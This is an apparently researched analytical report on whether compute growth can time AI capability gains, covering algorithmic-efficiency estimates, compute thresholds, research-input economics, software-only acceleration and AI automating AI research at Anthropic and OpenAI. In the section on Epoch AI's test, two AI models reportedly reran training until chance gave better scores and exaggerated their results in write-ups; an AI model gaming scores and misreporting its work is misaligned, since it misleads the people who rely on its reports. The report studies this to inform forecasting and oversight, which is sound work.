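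The standard historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a formula to over 200 results on two tests of text prediction, from models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year, which most later work rounds to three. They also found that growth in compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance, and better algorithms for the rest.

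The threefold figure is less certain than its wide use suggests. A recalculation on updated data gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The formula also falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho, who led the study, accepts that this assumption could have biased the result substantially in either direction.

Newer studies measure capability more broadly and mostly find faster efficiency gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Its formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so it can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper's main method estimates the efficiency gain at sixfold a year, but two other methods give about tenfold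 and twentyfold.

Whitfill and colleagues derived a rate from METR's time horizons by rearranging the first equation of their model:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon ÷ ε) − growth of training compute

As before, ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. The result was about 3.5-fold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest of the well-known estimates, based on models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took a set of capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how fast the compute needed to reach each level fell. The median reduction was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but reductions for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Critics replied that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, which would inflate the result. Scher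 expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Ho's best guess, after reviewing these studies, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The low figures mostly describe pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The higher figures also include some of the gains from later training. Policy documents tend to use the lower end. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, cites the 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold.

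### Experiments that rebuild old models

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by training models with old and new methods and comparing them, rather than inferring it from published models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for methods from 2012 to 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Most of the changes they tested on small models saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap. Even with estimates for the innovations they did not test, the total gain at small scale was below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

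Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap to model size. They compared the Transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated this widening gap to about 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023 though far below the largest runs, and added the gain from a better balance between model size and training text. They estimate that methods became 3,360 times as efficient over the period, improving by a factor of about 2.1 each year. These two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

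If this is right, a hardware clock misses less algorithmic progress than the objection implies. Some of what researchers record as algorithmic progress comes from old inventions that yield larger gains as compute grows, and those gains would not have appeared without the extra hardware. Algorithmic progress would also have no single rate, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models with a fixed design gains about 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold, so it shows no yearly gain by that comparison.

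However, the experiments used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP per model, and the conclusion concerns models with ten thousand times as much. Over such a long extrapolation, a small error in the measured slopes would change the total considerably.

A more recent experiment suggests that chip counts also miss progress from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data raised efficiency 12-fold over the oldest, and the newest recipe raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the benefits overlapped here too.

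Patel and Han list several reasons why their rate is so low. Their models were small, their tests were easy multiple-choice questions, and they left out synthetic data (text written by other models) and the later stages of training. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones. Still, better data would make some of the higher estimates more plausible. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds it hard to believe that their designs alone could explain such a gain, since they are fairly similar.

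### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Any rule that names a fixed amount of training compute weakens as methods improve. Suppose a government sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute have a dangerous capability. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for the same capability falls tenfold in 1 / log₁₀(g) years, or about 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP then has the same capability, but the rule doesn't cover it.

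| Source | What the estimate describes | Efficiency gain per year | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public data and recipes | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, tests of text prediction | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5× | 1.8 years |
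| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All stages of training | 10× | 1 year |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16–60× | 7–10 months |

A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes 100,000 H100s about a month at 40% of their peak speed. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after 2.1 years, and 1,000 could after 4.2. Few companies have 100,000 H100s, but almost anyone with a few million dollars can rent a thousand. The cost falls faster than the number of chips because chips also get cheaper. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before, the cost of training a model that capable falls tenfold in about a year and a half.

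*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that as algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, and training would eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. It adds that if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

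### Better models at the frontier and cheaper models behind it

The same improvement in methods helps leading developers and those behind them in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the term "performance effect" for a developer's ability to train a better model than before on a fixed budget. There is also an "access effect", in which a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

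Efficiency gains alone don't let smaller developers overtake the leaders, because the leaders can use the better methods too. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of those who spend most on compute, and to spread later. Anticipating new capabilities requires knowing the performance effect at the largest developers, while the access effect determines how long a threshold will keep a capability from others.

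The difference between the access effect and the performance effect matters when choosing a number from the table. Scher's estimate measures the access effect, which should be higher because, once a leading model exists, other developers can train on its output and know that the goal is achievable. The performance effect is harder to observe, because measuring it would require training a model with last year's methods and this year's compute, which nobody does. An evaluator who applied a rate of 60-fold a year to the frontier would greatly overestimate its progress. A regulator who applied threefold a year to the spread of an existing capability might find within a year that it had spread further than expected.

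### Signs that capability has outrun hardware

Capability has recently grown faster than the hardware trend predicts. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, although OpenAI's compute only quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. Putting both rates into the formula of Whitfill and colleagues gives an efficiency gain of about 18-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. The 18-fold figure is unreliable because it assumes that ε still has the value they measured on two older model families, and reinforcement learning may have changed that value. But the figure still shows how much of the recent growth compute alone does not explain.

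The acceleration also appears outside METR's software tasks. The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier numbered generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, released that February, at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Yet it very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage after pretraining, where new techniques gave larger gains per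 dollar. It lacked the time and compute for the experiments needed to apply those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

A shortage of chips also played a part. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have required a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

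The GPT-5 case is strong evidence against a hardware clock based on the final training run, which would have gone backward between February and August 2025. It is only weak evidence against a clock based on OpenAI's total compute, which would have kept moving forward. Over the same year, the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion because experiments used more of it.

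GPT-5 was only partly an exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase. The largest training runs kept growing, but they did not always produce the best models.

Prices have also fallen faster than hardware improvements can explain. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

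This is the cost of running a model, so it gives little direct information about training. Only part of the fall comes from better algorithms. Chips also got cheaper, and Roodman and Bye suggest companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these influences by looking only at openly available models, where many companies compete to offer the same model, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Its estimate of the algorithmic part is about threefold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The 13-fold figure measures how quickly AI capabilities become affordable to use, so multiplying it by the growth of training compute would be a mistake.

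### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A full count of training FLOP includes this work, but it was negligible before reasoning models arrived. Until then, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With new post-training techniques, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5's performance.

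Tripling post-training compute could also now improve a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Starting from the illustrative budget, this would raise the total only from $202 million to $206 million, far short of a trigger set at a fourfold rise in training compute. Outsiders can't easily correct for this, because developers publish very little about how much compute they use for post-training.

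Training FLOP counts don't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model can improve its results by writing more intermediate steps or trying a problem several times. According to Epoch AI, the early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. Part of that gain came from longer answers, which users pay for each time. A model that passed its safety tests with little compute for answering might be considerably more capable when given more.

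But longer answers don't seem to explain the whole acceleration. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, recalculated the growth of time horizons while counting only successes below various cost limits. The doubling time stayed at around three months even under the strictest limits. This result could be misleading if models succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

The answer-time compute a task requires also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports. A capability that is too expensive for most users at first may soon become affordable.

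Unlike a count of training FLOP, installed compute includes the chips that run models to answer queries. It can show that the world has more capacity for long reasoning, but not which models use that capacity or what they achieve.

Distillation creates a third gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed 3% of the compute. The student's compute count usually leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Synthetic data causes the same problem when a large model writes training text for a smaller one.

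Distillation mostly speeds up the access effect. A student model can approach its teacher's capabilities with little compute, but distillation alone doesn't produce a model better than the best existing teacher. Hardware growth can therefore still help predict when the teacher will arrive, but low-compute copies may follow much sooner than a hardware-based forecast would suggest. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would give a more accurate total, but making the copy would still take little compute.

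### Whether the gains were one-off

Defenders of the hardware clock can reply that reinforcement learning gave only a temporary boost. It started at about 1% of the training budget, so developers could increase it many times over without buying many more chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Another tenfold increase would then require several times the whole training budget, and progress would again depend on new hardware.

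This was a common view in 2025. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned in May that progress might slow once reinforcement learning used all the compute available. In September, Epoch AI judged that post-training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Capability growth had not started to slow by the autumn of 2026, though it should have if the reply were correct. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored about 137 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2024. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is a gain of 14 to 15 points a year, the same fast rate as before. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI updates the index as new results come in, but it shows no sign of a return to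 6 points a year.

The trend has continued, but reinforcement learning may no longer be the cause. New data centers opened in the meantime and gave developers more compute for every stage of training. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 to the use of AI in research. One temporary source of growth may have shrunk as others replaced it, and public data aren't enough to separate their effects.

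Algorithmic progress may consist largely of one-off gains, such as the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. The prices that Roodman and Bye tracked show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The price of reaching a new score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first. Two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold, but by then developers have reached higher scores whose prices are falling fast. Each gain runs out, but algorithms keep improving overall as long as developers find new ones.

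One-off algorithmic gains come at irregular times, so the clock's error is hard to correct with an average rate. The error also lasts. If a technique cuts the compute needed for a given result tenfold, developers keep that gain after the technique stops improving, and a clock that doesn't count it stays behind by a factor of ten. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that equals about 17 months of hardware growth.

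## Whether algorithmic progress needs growing hardware

Researchers usually test a new training method by training one model with it and one without it, then repeating the comparison at larger sizes. If discoveries depend on a growing supply of such experiments, hardware growth sets the pace of algorithmic progress too, and chip counts still track both. This is a stronger argument for using hardware as a timing signal than the claim that recent algorithmic gains were one-off. The argument fails if researchers can make up for missing experiments with more thinking, because AI systems may soon do vast amounts of that thinking on existing chips.

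### Research labor and research compute

Economists treat research as a production process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labor, data, and compute as inputs to AI progress, with compute used for training, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. A shortage of any of these inputs could hold progress back. A company can move chips from one use to another, so running more AI systems for research may leave fewer chips for experiments.

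Research elasticity is the percentage by which research effort rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Research effort here means the speed of algorithmic progress at a given level of difficulty. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assumes in its AI Futures Model that ten times the research compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. This is an elasticity of about 0.4 (log₁₀ 2.5), so doubling the compute raises research effort by about a third. The group based the figure on interviews and surveys, not on measurements.

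An elasticity works well for modest changes. To predict what happens when labor grows a thousandfold and compute doesn't, we also need the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a month. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are needed in a fixed ratio, here one to one. The laboratory could add 900 AI systems as good as its staff and would still complete only 100 experiments a month. If σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes, so thinking harder about which experiments to run is as good as running more of them. Research effort is then the average of the two inputs. Ten times the labor with the same compute gives (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times the research effort, and adding more labor always increases it.

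The table shows how research effort changes when labor grows and compute stays fixed. It uses the standard formula for a constant σ and gives both inputs equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 10× the labor | Research effort with 1,000× the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5× | 500× |

When the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is below 1, economists call the two inputs complements, and adding labor alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. There is no ceiling when σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labor alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

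### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs should be easy to exchange. If the ratio had hardly moved, they would be hard to exchange. In the model, σ is the slope of this line:

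ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

With 27 data points, one for each company and year, the slope was 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.58% when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, labor can easily replace compute, and a fixed stock of chips would not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

But frontier models grew enormously over the same period, and researchers may have to run larger experiments as the models grow to learn what works at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate implies that extra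 researchers achieve almost nothing without extra frontier experiments.

The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If the price of a FLOP halves while frontier training runs grow tenfold, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. This is what one expects if compute and labor are substitutes and companies were buying raw compute, which was getting cheaper, but it points to complements if they were buying frontier experiments, whose price rose faster than wages.

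Neither number deserves much weight. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used more compute for experiments than for final training runs that year. The assumption also keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the very close fit of that version (R² = 0.98) is poor evidence that it is right.

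The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and another way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. Adding training compute to the regression also made the slope disappear, although the slope should have stayed the same if raw compute were the right input.

The dispute is mainly about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of the frontier scale, they can run a thousand tests with the compute for one frontier run. Testing at a fixed fraction of frontier scale doesn't remove the compute bottleneck, but shrinking that fraction over time could, for example if AI systems learned to draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller tests. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design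 grows with scale, so anyone who had compared the two only in small models would have underestimated the Transformer.

### What a halt in compute growth would do

The AI Futures Model includes both labor and compute, so forecasters can use it to examine what happens when compute stops growing. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. With the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project prefers, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later.

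| Training and research compute stop growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | more than 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

A rough calculation explains the nine-year delay. Research compute now grows about threefold a year and human research labor about twofold. The forecasters expect these rates to fall to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030 if very advanced AI has not arrived by then. At an elasticity of 0.4, growth in compute multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 each year. Growth in labor multiplies it by only 1.1 to 1.2, because the model assumes that a hundred times as many people would do only two or three times as much research. Compute growth therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress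 would eventually run at about 30% of the speed it would otherwise have had.

The slowdown takes years to build up. On the day of the halt, every laboratory has the same chips it would have had without one. A year later, a laboratory that would have tripled its research compute has a third of what it expected, but this still supports about 65% of the expected research effort. Over the first twelve years, algorithmic progress averages about half its normal speed. Larger training runs, which the forecasters credit with about half of overall progress, stop contributing. Overall progress therefore averages about a quarter of its normal speed, so the progress expected in the three years from 2027 to 2030 takes twelve years.

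A halt to hardware growth in 2029 delays the Automated Coder by only one year because laboratories keep using the chips they already have. Two more years of threefold annual growth before the halt would give them nine times the research compute, equivalent to about 2.4 times the research effort, along with larger models and better algorithms. The Automated Coder would then be only 1.2 years away at normal speed, and laboratories would do much of the remaining work before the missing chips made a large difference. The halt would therefore extend the remaining time from 1.2 years to 2.2 rather than quadruple it.

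The rough calculation leaves out the labor of AI systems, which would weaken the effect of a halt, and the tendency of coding labor to run short of experiments as it grows, which would strengthen the effect. The forecasters guess that these omissions roughly cancel. A different elasticity would change the dates considerably. In the time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues, where research compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, a permanent halt would eventually stop progress.

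If the AI Futures Model is roughly right, hardware growth sets the pace of algorithmic progress, but with a delay of several years. Hardware growth would then be a fair guide to the pace of progress over a decade, but a poor guide in the year after compute growth changes.

### The case for software-only acceleration

Hardware growth would fail completely as a timing signal under software-only acceleration. AI systems doing research would find better methods, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and each round would take less time than the one before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the case for taking this possibility seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who published an analysis of the question in 2025, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

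Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

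Such a workforce would speed up research at first, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the time-horizon model, the exponent λ stands for the first effect and β for the second. When AI does all the research, the amount of labor grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency A, because better methods let the same chips run more researchers. If labor is the only input, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

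Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is 1, and gradually fades if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. Efficiency would have risen about 500-fold, or 2.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), without any new chips.

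Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that better software would add six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, equal to about five years of progress at the ordinary rate. The author describes the essay as more speculative than usual, but a timing signal based on training compute would miss nearly all of a change that large.

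### The case against it

The formula for accelerating progress has no term for experiments. If labor and compute are complements, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. The growth rate of A is then proportional to 1/A^β, which falls as ideas get harder to find. Progress could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also produce ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

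Even at σ = 1, where research effort has no ceiling, fixed compute seriously limits progress because labor counts only in proportion to its weight. With the weight of about two thirds that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, r would have to exceed 1.5, instead of 1, for acceleration to last. The averages of 1.40 and 1.01 give an r of 1.39, so they produce no lasting acceleration here, although they make progress ten times as fast within a year and a half when labor is the only input.

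Better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves. A method that doubles the efficiency of experiments also doubles the efficiency of frontier training runs, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

The estimates of r are also uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1. The data come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upward. The bias is a particular problem here because the argument concerns what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Other errors could make r too low. Most estimates ignore post-training, and they count researchers without adjusting for ability, although a few brilliant researchers may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

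Tasks that AI can't do would also slow research. Suppose AI completes 90% of the research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. Research becomes ten times as fast, and making the AI more efficient doesn't speed it up further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates improvements that make AI labor cheaper from improvements that let AI take over more tasks. Its model leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

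Time is also a limit, because frontier training runs can last three months or more. However, companies can repeatedly improve an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one.

The mechanism proposed for software-only acceleration is coherent, but the main numerical evidence for it comes from a period when hardware was growing. The evidence on compute bottlenecks is mixed, as Chan and colleagues say, so a shortage of chips can't be relied on to hold back automated research.

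### AI doing AI research in 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a research project from start to finish. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a post-training technique. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique humans recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this technique.

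Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its technique slowed training, and correcting for time and for changes outside the task's scope lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both AIs repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data did better but did not match the original result. Even with the right idea, the AIs had trouble carrying it out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the original researchers rejected both results. AI agents with such weak judgment can't yet make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them better.

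AI does much better where success is easy to check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum.

AI already does a large part of the work inside the leading companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for automation. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

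Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of the research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On more than 90% of the work, it did at least large portions under close human direction. It did not reach level 5, full autonomy, in any area Anthropic measured.

The index describes who does the work rather than how fast research goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also helps with much of the rest.

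METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, which is better evidence on speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has done little fully autonomous work so far. This helps explain how AI could fail Epoch AI's test and still double the pace of progress. Anthropic also has stronger internal models than the ones Epoch AI tested.

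METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout. The finding shows that algorithmic progress can speed up without faster hardware growth, but not that it would continue if hardware stopped growing.

METR saw no sign that a lack of experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times and that it is not confident in this assessment. Outsiders can't check the judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The index of model scores may also exaggerate the acceleration,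 because it covers easily verified tasks and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest that extra labor already has diminishing returns. In October, they estimated that the best internal model made them up to twelve times as productive, while overall progress only doubled. METR treats these self-reports as very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the whole company.

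Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that labor would have to become about five times as fast to double overall progress. In the AI Futures Model, the figure is about eight. Anthropic had expected to need about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times what it was then seeing. If staff are about twelve times as productive, Anthropic's estimate was much too high. All of these figures imply that labor is only one of several inputs, but they don't show whether the main limit is experiments or tasks that AI can't do.

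METR's findings surprised several forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses about a year of data and assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those Claude already does.

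### Findings that would show the clock failing

METR's findings are already evidence against forecasting capabilities from hardware growth alone. Refuting the stronger claim, that algorithmic progress slows when hardware growth does, would require a company whose research compute stayed flat while its methods kept improving as fast as before. OpenAI and Anthropic can't provide that test while their compute grows several-fold a year. Even at a company with flat compute, a few months of normal progress would be weak evidence, because in the AI Futures Model a laboratory loses only about a third of its expected research effort in the first year after compute growth halts.

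Experiments at different model sizes could give an answer sooner. Researchers could rank new methods in small tests and then check the ranking at frontier scale. If the rankings agreed, and if the tests could shrink each year without becoming less reliable, a fixed stock of chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. Hardware would then only weakly limit algorithmic progress. If the best methods at frontier scale often looked unpromising in small tests, hardware growth would be a more reliable timing signal.

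How companies use their chips would also be informative. If a company moved a large share of its research compute from experiments to running AI researchers, and its algorithms improved faster, that would be evidence that AI labor can replace experiments. If AI researchers instead spent much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and adding more AI researchers didn't speed up progress, compute would be the bottleneck.

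Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Anthropic has started to publish some information about its use of compute. Mint reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute went to safety work in one week of July. Estimating σ would require data on the split between experiments and AI researchers, over several years and from more than one company.

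## Compute growth as a schedule for safety evaluations

A company can use compute growth to decide when to test its models even if it predicts capability poorly. An evaluation trigger only has to prompt new tests before a model has changed so much that the old results no longer apply.

### What a company counts and what it tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, used a two-stage system. Staff first compared a model with the last one that had gone through full testing. The model then needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order an assessment in other cases. A model that met none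 of these conditions needed no further tests.

Anthropic defined a new model's effective compute as the training compute that older methods would have needed to match its scores. A company can estimate this from how its older models' scores on the same tasks rise with training compute. The new model reaches the trigger when its effective compute is four times that of the last tested model. Better algorithms increase effective compute because they raise the scores. But the measure applied only to pretrained models, before fine-tuning. Anthropic had no metric for later improvements, so it used elapsed time for those.

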